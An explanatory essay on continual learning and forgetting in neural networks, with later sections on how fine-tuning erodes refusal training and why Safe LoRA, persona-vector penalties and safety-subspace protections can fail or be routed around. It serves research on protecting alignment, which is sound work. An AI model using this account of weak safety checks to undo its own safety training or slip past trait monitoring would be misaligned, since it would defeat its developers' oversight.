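A Simplex monitor intervenes only near the edge of the safe region. Learning-based model predictive control, which Anil Aswani and colleagues published in 2013, accounts for safety in every decision. A predictive controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The learning-based version uses a fixed model with a known maximum error to determine which plans are safe, and a learned model to choose the best of them.

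For example, the water in a tank is 9 metres deep and must never exceed 10. The operator wants 9.8. According to the fixed model, the level rises by the amount pumped in, give or take 0.4 metres. The learned model predicts that a leak will remove 0.3 metres during the next step, so pumping in 1.1 would reach the target. But if the learned model is wrong, the level could reach 10.5. The safety constraint allows pumping in at most 0.6, since 9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 10. The controller must also be able to drain at least 0.4 metres per step, so that a safe plan still exists afterwards.

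If the learned model is right, the tank ends up at 9.3 metres and misses its target. If it is wrong, the tank still doesn't overflow. Bad learning can therefore make performance worse but can't break the constraint, however quickly the learned model changes. The guarantee holds only if the real error stays within the assumed maximum of 0.4. If the error reaches 0.5, the level can reach 10.1 metres. Assuming a larger maximum makes the controller more cautious.

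### Neural networks that learn at several speeds

In neural networks, the main reason to separate speeds is to protect memory. The idea comes partly from the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, and the neocortex gradually extracts general knowledge from them. A single system that learned quickly would overwrite old knowledge, and one slow enough to avoid this would fail to record events that happen only once.

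*NeuroSynth* (2026) applies this division to reinforcement learning on three tasks in sequence. After training on the third task, the network retained only 35% of its performance on the second, but a standard algorithm retained none, a clear difference over six runs.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from two speeds to many. In an ordinary language model, the weights stay fixed after training, while the attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones, works afresh on every new text. The paper treats these as the two extremes of a range, with update frequencies of zero and infinity, and places between them a chain of blocks with different update intervals. A block with interval C stays fixed for C tokens (pieces of words) while it collects corrections, then applies their sum and starts again. With intervals of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and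 32,000 tokens, a text of 320,000 tokens would change the fastest block 640 times and the slowest ten times. If new material overwrites something in one block, another block may still contain it.

Their model, Hope, combines this chain with a fast part that computes its own training targets and learning rates as it processes input. The component of the fast part that forms lookup queries doesn't modify itself. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, also leaves that component outside the self-modifying loop.

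At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, compared with 53.4% for a standard Transformer. The chain of blocks accounts for only part of this gain. Removing it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.24 to 13.04. Removing weight decay, a form of leakage, raised it more, to 13.71. On finding one of several similar facts in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 15%, while the Transformer and a variant of Hope that kept ordinary attention both scored 61%.

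The clearest evidence about forgetting comes from a test in which models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had learned. Each added memory level reduced the loss, and with three extra levels the model did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. In other tests, performance fell when the slowest block updated more often. Behrouz and colleagues don't regard forgetting as solved.

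One weakness is that the schedules coincide. In the example above, all four blocks change together at every 32,000th token, so no block still holds the older version. A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), adds a phase in which the model takes in little or no new data. Before a fast block changes, the model trains newly activated weights in a slower block to reproduce what the fast one has learned. It then "dreams", writing practice material for itself and keeping what improves its performance.

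One test measured how well a model could answer questions about a passage it had studied but could no longer consult. It answered 31.9% correctly without having studied the passage and 48.9% with the full method. SEAL, an earlier system that trains on its own self-edits, reached 46.7%. Without dreaming, the full method's score fell to 35.7%, whereas reducing the number of memory levels from four to two lowered it by less than one point. On this test, most of the gain came from the practice material that dreaming provides, and little came from the different speeds of the extra memory levels. However, the test covers recently learned facts, so it is a poor measure of what slow memory is for.

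Other recent work has the same gap. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) gives a language model an external memory with linked fast and slow variables. An initial check on a stream of Wikipedia documents found that the slow variable was necessary, but there have been no larger tests yet. *Memoir* (2026) examines when a model should write to its fast memory, and acknowledges that an experiment can't show whether slow consolidation works unless it measures long-term forgetting.

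## Does limiting how far a neural network moves prevent forgetting?

Slow memory blocks protect old knowledge by changing rarely. Engineers can also protect it by letting the whole network keep learning while holding it close to a version that worked. Such a scope limit needs a measure of distance, which could be how far the weights have moved, how many of them have changed, or how differently the network behaves. These measures often give conflicting results.

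### Measuring what a network forgets

When the two-weight network learned task B, its answer on task A changed because both tasks use the first weight. In a large network, most weights contribute to many abilities, and the gradient for new data carries no information about the old ones. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves an extreme result for a simplified model that mixes old and new behaviour in adjustable shares. If the training data contains only new behaviour, the loss keeps falling as the share of old behaviour shrinks to zero, even though the model can represent the old behaviour perfectly.

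To measure forgetting, researchers test the network on every task after each stage of training. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) defines two standard summaries of the results. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on every task but the last, measured from just after the network learned each task to the end of training. Suppose a network scores 90%, 85% and 80% on three tasks just after learning each one, and 70%, 80% and 80% at the end. Its average accuracy is 77%, and its backward transfer is −12.5 points, the average of −20 and −5.

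Backward transfer misses some kinds of damage. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to driving software, includes simulated drives in which the score fell by 0.130 by the time the software finished learning and by only 0.007 afterwards. Backward transfer counts only the second fall. Gains in some scenarios can also hide losses in others. On average, an update to one driving planner flipped the outcome in 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning, yet the net success rate fell by at most 6 percentage points.

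### Springs of different stiffness

The first influential distance limit for neural networks was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It works as if a spring attached each weight to its old value. When the network learns task B after task A, the training program minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − aᵢ)²,

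where θᵢ is a weight, aᵢ is its value after task A, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance to task A. To estimate the importance, the program measures how fast the log-probability of the network's outputs changes with that weight, then squares this and averages it over the data. This average is the Fisher information.

Suppose two weights start at 0, with importances of 100 and 1, and task B pulls both towards 1 through the loss ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)². With λ = 1, a weight of importance F settles at 1/(1 + F), so the important weight moves by about 0.01 and the other by 0.5. The table compares this with training without springs, and with training in which both springs are equally stiff and the total damage to task A is the same.

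| Limit | Moves of the two weights | Loss on B (1 at the start) | Rise in loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 and 1 | 0 | 50.5 |
| equal springs | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| EWC | 0.01 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a kind of leakage that pulls each weight back toward its old value, at a different rate for each weight, so neither weight reaches 1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, rearranging the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Pulling every weight equally strongly toward its old value preserved the first task much better but left little capacity to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first. The researchers then trained agents on ten Atari games. Each game counted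 for at most 1 point, given for playing at human level. Without EWC, an agent's total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though they also had a separate short-term memory and a few reserved parameters for each game.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original, and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed learning. EWC can do far worse on other problems. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a network that learned three monitoring tasks in turn. Without protection against forgetting, its detection score on the first task, monitoring a boiler, fell from 1.000 to 0.821. EWC cut average forgetting across the tasks only from 0.139 to 0.135.

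One weakness of EWC is that it rates the importance of each weight separately and ignores combinations of weights. In the two-weight network, task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so both weights look equally important. With λ = 1, EWC moves the network from (1, 1) to (2, 1) when it learns task B. The network then outputs 2 on task B instead of the correct 3, and its output on task A rises from the correct 2 to 3. Solving both tasks requires limiting the direction of the change, for example with gradient projection.

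### Which distance predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of change that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They compared two ways of further training a model that has already been trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

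The researchers used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They also tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, even without an explicit limit on how far the model could move. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting when it achieved similar gains.

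Testing many measures of change as predictors of forgetting would have taken a lot of computation on language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that handled pictures of digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many different patterns of output were equally correct. For each measure of change, they fitted a curve to the results and calculated R², the fraction of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

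| Measure of change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the new model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation, a simpler distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal signals | 0.52 to 0.55 |
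| Sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The number of changed weights didn't help explain forgetting either. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning alters only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format in which very small changes round to zero. At higher precision, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer confined to a few weights.

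For the language models, the KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to noise in their measurements. A separate experiment on the small network gives better evidence that the divergence isn't just a side effect of the training method. There, the researchers could calculate which set of correct answers was closest to the starting model, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

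### Why reinforcement learning moves less

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. Before training, it answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. If training removes the odd answers and keeps the ratio between the even ones, the probabilities become 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "8". The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that always gets the parity right. If the model instead learns from supervised examples that label every picture of an even digit "8", the divergence is 2.30 and the model scores no better.

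Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions and when answers are scored as right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct solution closest to the starting model. They also tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers or from learning which answers to avoid. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

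It is odd that a measurement on the new task can predict losses on old ones. In the two-weight network, the moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and to (3, −1) change the output on task B by the same amount, but only the first damages task A. So distance on the new task can't determine forgetting in general. It might still predict forgetting in practice if ordinary training rarely finds moves like the second. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism and that the relation may not hold for the largest models.

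### Later tests

Later studies have found mixed evidence for this relation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a biomedical one. Neither result is strong, because there were only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that a larger divergence went with more forgetting under evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights. It found no such relation under reinforcement learning, where old abilities stayed stable over a wide range of divergences.

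Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, challenged the idea that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They suspected that earlier tests were too easy because the models had already seen similar data, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. In the table, GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and CPO is the researchers' own.

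| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how differently the new and old models behave on earlier tasks, whereas the usual KL penalty compares them on the current task. Across three model sizes, they found no consistent benefit from this penalty, although it raised final accuracy by almost 4 points in this table.

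Measured on the old task, the KL divergence does give a guarantee. If D is the average divergence per token, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and B the range of possible scores, the old task's score can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2).

For answers of 100 tokens and scores from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0002 per token means the score can fall by at most 0.1. The bound is useful only for very small changes, because at 0.02 per token it reaches 1, which is the whole range of scores.

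Measuring this divergence directly requires the old data, but for small moves it is approximately ½ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − aᵢ)², which is EWC's penalty with λ = 1. CPO simplifies this by protecting the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that these tend to be important. When Luo and colleagues protected the same number of weights at random, final accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as with GSPO. Protecting the weights that had moved most, but with an EWC-style quadratic penalty, gave 57.4%. A quadratic penalty's pull weakens near the old value, so many weights can drift slightly. CPO instead penalises the absolute size of a move. Its pull is equally strong however small the move, so a weight stays at its old value unless the new task pulls on it harder than the penalty does.

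The kind of model may explain part of the disagreement about reinforcement learning. *CFA* (2026) reports severe forgetting in models that handle images and text, but much less in four text-only models. Even text models can forget during a single run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual mathematics and logic questions, and finds that replay, which mixes earlier material back into training, reduces the forgetting that a model doesn't recover from.

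Replay also lets a developer measure behaviour on old tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL limit on replayed data prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. A language model can generate approximate samples of its earlier training data, so the developer may not need to store the originals.

### Limiting which parameters may change

Another way to limit the scope of changes is to freeze most of the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common type of adapter, training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen block of d by k weights. With a rank of r, the two matrices contain r × (d + k) adjustable numbers. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which uses LoRA to update a simulation of a 3D-printing process, recommends a small rank for mild changes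 in conditions and a larger one for severe changes. The rank doesn't limit how far the weights can move, because doubling every number in both matrices makes the change to the model four times as large without changing the rank.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used the new material to decide which parameters to update. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. For each new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that the model used most heavily for that fact relative to ordinary text.

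Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. It learned about the same number of facts with each method, but its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Forgetting also depends on which slots are updated. When they chose the same number of slots by how heavily the new fact used them, without checking how heavily ordinary text used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The limit applies to each update separately, so if no two facts shared a slot, a thousand updates could change half the memory.

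In their experiments, the model had its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that were already trained, and again found rapid learning with little forgetting. Models that were fully fine-tuned learned less, and their mathematical reasoning was severely damaged.

The most vulnerable parameters may be ones the new material hardly uses. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. This is probably because each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so an absent token's score only goes down. Protecting those weights prevented 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings (training was unstable in the other), with no loss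 of new learning. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the limit has to apply while the model learns.

### What remembering costs

All these limits restrict new learning to some extent. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

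Forgetting can be reduced with surprisingly little loss of performance on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that researchers have made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is by choosing settings that maximise the score on the new task. On one tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples reduced new performance by 1 percentage point and preserved 9 points of old performance. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, a newer on-policy method that trains a model to match a copy of itself that has been given an example answer, without giving the model that answer. For both methods, they chose the settings with the highest sum of old and new scores. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

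| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Average loss on old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Pushing supervised fine-tuning to its best chemistry score added 2.2 points but reduced old ability by another 7.1 points. On the bar exam, a harder case, when Joshi and colleagues limited forgetting to 2 points, the supervised gain fell from 23.3 points to 7.3 and the self-distillation gain fell to 8.6. Raising the limit to 3 points increased the self-distillation gain to 18.5 but didn't help supervised fine-tuning.

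The results undermine the claim that a model must train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. They don't necessarily contradict the link with KL divergence, because gentle supervised training may also keep the model close to its original behaviour. They count more strongly against limits on weight distance, because Joshi and colleagues measured the movement of the weights in several ways and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't. They still had to test old abilities to find safe settings, although testing three of the nine categories led to the same choices as testing all nine.

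### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose plasticity without any limit on how far it moves. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network.

Part of the problem is that some units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the unit's input is x − b, where x always lies between 0 and 1. If an unusually large update moves b to 2, the input is always negative and the output is always zero. Small changes to b then don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and further training can't make the unit respond again.

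A tight distance limit might prevent the large update, but it can't repair the unit afterwards, because it holds the unit near the values at which it stopped working. The limit can also make the network more rigid with each task. If a weight has an importance of 1 to each of ten earlier tasks, and EWC anchors all ten springs at the same value, their combined stiffness is 10. A pull that once moved the weight by 0.5 then moves it by only 0.09.

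Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) builds on their code but instead adds a layer before each unit to control how often it responds. Both remedies may require large changes in weights that barely affect the output. For instance, a program can give a dead unit new input weights and set its output weights to zero, which lets the unit learn again without changing the network's answers at all. A tight limit on how far the weights move would block this repair, but a limit on how much the network's behaviour changes would allow it. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) makes a similar case for penalising changes in a network's predictions, which leaves its internal parts free to adapt.

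### Maintenance at Bosch

Factories often can't keep old data because there is too much of it, or because company rules or technical systems prevent it. In a later version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a method for such cases at the engineering company Bosch. The task was predictive maintenance, which uses machine data to anticipate faults.

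Their method, ReCL, recovers approximate old examples from the network's weights. In certain networks, training brings the weights close to a weighted sum of the gradients for the training examples. ReCL starts with random examples and adjusts them until their gradients add up to the current weights. It then mixes the reconstructed examples with the new data. The researchers report large gains on data from a high-volume precision-machining process and on streaming machine data. But if a program can rebuild training data from the weights, deleting the original files may not remove confidential information.

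*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes another Bosch system, an assistant that has answered maintenance questions on a production line for eight months. It stores what it learns outside the network's weights, in a graph of linked facts that grows with user feedback. By April 2026 it had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The true error rate may be higher because nobody checked the unflagged answers. Training on shared weights can overwrite earlier knowledge, but adding a fact to the graph leaves the other facts unchanged. A wrong entry can still cause wrong answers until someone corrects it.

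## Can updates be confined to harmless directions?

A network that learns new tasks in shared weights can still protect old abilities if its updates avoid directions that harm them. Suppose the gradient for a new task is (3, 4), and changing the first weight would damage an old task, so the protected direction is (1, 0). The training program subtracts the gradient's component in that direction, (3, 0), and uses the remaining (0, 4) for the update. The new task still improves, at first 64% as fast as with the full gradient, because the squared lengths of the two gradients are 16 and 25.

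For several protected directions v, the rule is

new gradient = g − Σ (g · v) / (v · v) × v.

The protected directions must be at right angles to each other. If they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), subtracting the parts of the update (3, 4) that lie along each one gives (−3.5, 0.5), which still changes the first weight. The program must first replace (1, 1) with its part perpendicular to (1, 0), which is (0, 1). The subtraction then gives (0, 0). Two independent directions fill the whole plane, so a network with two weights can learn nothing more.

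### What to store about old tasks

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores examples from each old task and computes the loss gradient on them at every step. If the new gradient has a negative dot product with any old task's gradient, the step would make that task worse, so GEM replaces the new gradient with the nearest one that has no negative dot product with any of them. For example, if the new gradient is (3, 4) and an old one is (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the step helps both tasks, so GEM uses the new gradient unchanged. If the old gradient is (−1, 0), the dot product is −3, and GEM uses (0, 4) instead. This guarantees that a small enough step won't raise the average loss on any old task's stored examples, although single answers may get worse.

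In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network on 20 tasks in which the same handwritten digits appeared at different angles. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with gradient episodic memory (GEM) and 55% with elastic weight consolidation. With GEM, training on later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 5 points, an effect called backward transfer. GEM's main drawback is that it computes a gradient for every old task at every step.

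Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients instead of examples. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues used the gradients of the network's outputs. The gradient of the loss is almost zero for an example the network already gets right, so it carries little information about what to protect. Each update must be perpendicular to all the stored gradients. Small updates then leave the outputs on the corresponding examples unchanged, so performance on old tasks can't improve either.

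Each stored gradient contains one number for each weight, so the 200 gradients that Farajtabar and colleagues kept per task take as much space as 200 copies of the model. The computation for each update grows in the same proportion, according to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026).

Gradient projection memory (GPM) stores the main directions of the inputs that each layer received during old tasks. If a change to a layer's weights is perpendicular to an old input, the layer's output for that input doesn't change. The two-weight network kept its answer on task A because its change of (2, −2) was perpendicular to the input (1, 1). In a deep network, each layer then passes on the same signals as before, so the final answer doesn't change either. This guarantee holds for steps of any size, unlike those of GEM and OGD.

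The protection is exact only if the stored directions cover the old inputs completely. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, kept enough directions to account for 95 or 99% of the inputs' squared size, depending on the layer. A lower threshold leaves more room for learning but allows more interference. The table gives their results for ten tasks with rearranged digit images.

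| Method | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.6% | −14 points |
| GEM | 83.4% | −15 points |
| EWC | 90.0% | −4 points |
| GPM | 93.9% | −3 points |
| Training on all tasks together | 96.7% | not applicable |

GPM also used about 400 times less memory than OGD. But the rankings depend on the set-up. In Farajtabar and colleagues' own test on five such tasks, the network ended with 79.5% accuracy on the first task under OGD and 64.5% under EWC.

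### Where the protection fails

GEM and OGD treat the network's output as if it changed in proportion to the change in the weights. For example, a network with two weights in series outputs their product when its input is 1. At weights (1, 1), the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the perpendicular direction (1, −1) appears harmless. But moving the weights by (s, −s) changes the output to (1 + s)(1 − s), or 1 − s². The output falls by 1% when s = 0.1, 25% when s = 0.5 and 100% when s = 1.

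Smaller steps alone don't solve this. With a stored gradient, ten steps of (0.1, −0.1) end in the same place as one step of (1, −1). If the program recomputes the gradient after each step, ten steps that are each at least as long reduce the output only to about 0.90. But recomputing the gradient requires the old examples, which OGD was meant to avoid storing.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD doesn't forget if the network is so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with its weights, and if the memory is unlimited. The outputs for every stored training example then stay exactly the same through any number of later tasks. To see what happens in ordinary networks, they compared OGD with OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task.

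| Images | Weights per training example | Accuracy lost with OGD | Accuracy lost with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged digits | 2 | 9.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Everyday objects | 28 | 20.9 points | 21.6 points |
| Birds | 1,166 | 13.0 points | 12.9 points |

Recomputing the gradients helped in the two tests with few weights per example, where gradients change most during training. It made no difference in the other two, where the networks still forgot a lot, so outdated gradients can't be the whole explanation. Limited memory probably contributed, and even the ideal theorem covers only the stored training examples, not new examples of the same task. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) mentions the same two conditions and describes an agent that keeps only a limited store of past gradients.

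Protected directions also accumulate. After five dissimilar image tasks, GPM had blocked 78% of the available space. At that average rate, the space would run out during the seventh task. GPM's stronger guarantee uses up space quickly. In a layer with 100 outputs, protecting one input direction rules out 100 independent changes to the weights, one for each output, whereas OGD rules out one for each stored gradient.

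Control engineers know a similar effect from recursive least squares, which *ORFit* (2022) connects with OGD. In recursive least squares, the adaptation gain falls separately in each direction the data covers, until the learner can hardly change along those directions.

### Safe LoRA and the problem of sign

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this even if the new data is harmless. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on 100 ordinary mathematics problems, then gave them 520 harmful requests. Another model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B.

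If safety training had its own directions in a model's weights, developers could protect them as they would protect an old task. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of a special structure. In its experiments with synthetic data, safety training made small changes to a layer's weights that moved unsafe inputs into directions that don't affect the layer's output.

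*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) looks for the safety directions by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. The difference for each layer is called the alignment matrix. After the model is fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, Safe LoRA projects the adapter's update for each layer onto the directions in this matrix. If the projected update differs too much from the original, Safe LoRA uses the projected one instead. In the layers it alters, it therefore confines updates to the alignment directions rather than keeping them away from those directions. The method needs no training data.

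Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then applied Safe LoRA. The resulting model scored 1.06 for harmfulness on a similar five-point scale and 6.3 out of 10 for general usefulness. A faster approximation of the projection did slightly better on both measures than the exact version. About 11% of the layers needed projection in this model, and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

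The approximation also changes the size of an update. For an alignment matrix with 0.2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it multiplies changes along the first direction by 0.18 and along the second by 0.04, whereas the exact projection leaves both unchanged. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shrinking the update rather than from choosing its direction.

A projection onto the alignment directions also keeps a change regardless of its sign. Adding the alignment matrix to the base model makes it safer, and subtracting the matrix from the safe model restores the base model. Both changes lie entirely within the alignment directions, so the exact projection would let through even an update that completely undid the safety training.

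Adaptive control has the same problem in a simpler form. The MIT rule works only if the designer knows the sign of the plant's gain, meaning whether a larger input raises or lowers the output. If someone replaces the workshop's heater with a cooler but doesn't change the controller, the controller will respond to a cold room by increasing the power, which makes the room colder. In the error equation for the MIT rule, a plant gain of the wrong sign makes c negative, so the error grows however small the adaptation gain is.

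### Blocking traits inside the model

Other methods find directions in a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it processes text. To compute one of Anthropic's persona vectors, researchers collect answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and answers that don't, then subtract the second group's average activation from the first's. If the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (1, 0). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use such a vector to monitor the trait, or can suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations while the model runs.

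One way to use these vectors as direction limits is to penalise any change along them during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two failed attempts at this kind of penalty. When the developers of persona vectors tried it, training pushed the model to represent the trait along other directions. In a 2026 experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, a penalty on internal features linked to misbehaviour had stopped working by the second pass through the data. If a trait depends on the sum of two signals and the penalty covers only the first, training can still strengthen the trait by raising the second.

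Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted directions from the activations during training instead of penalising them. The model can't use those directions to fit the new data, though it can still use any that the researchers missed. To find the directions, the researchers compare the original model with one that has learned to misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses almost the same operation but finds its directions without first making a model misbehave. Finding every unwanted direction may be difficult. For example, later work found several independent directions that control refusal, which researchers had thought a single direction controlled.

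Developers can also leave training unrestricted and correct the model afterwards. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) introduces SafetyLock, a method based on the finding that safety-related activations change little during fine-tuning. It takes directions from the original model and applies them to the fine-tuned one. In models trained on toxic data, this reduced the share of harmful requests they complied with from 60% to below 1%.

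### Are safety directions separate from everything else?

Protecting safety directions hinders a model's other learning if that learning needs the same directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Like Hsu and colleagues, they compared base models with safety-trained versions and ranked the directions by how much safety training had changed the weights along them.

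In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the update along either the top-ranked half of the directions or an equal number of random directions. Both parts contained about the same share of the update. These are the results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, with harmfulness again scored from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
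|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Random half | 52% | 1.68 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

Changes along the top alignment directions affected both useful and harmful behaviour more than changes along random directions did. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top alignment directions from the update, accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but accuracy fell faster, so targeting the supposed safety directions was worse than choosing directions at random.

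They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. If safety had its own region, harmful fine-tuning and safety training should overlap most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the example they present for models with ordinary alignment training, the largest overlap was between harmful and useful fine-tuning. For models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between that safety training and useful fine-tuning. Activations showed a similar pattern. Those from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from mathematics questions.

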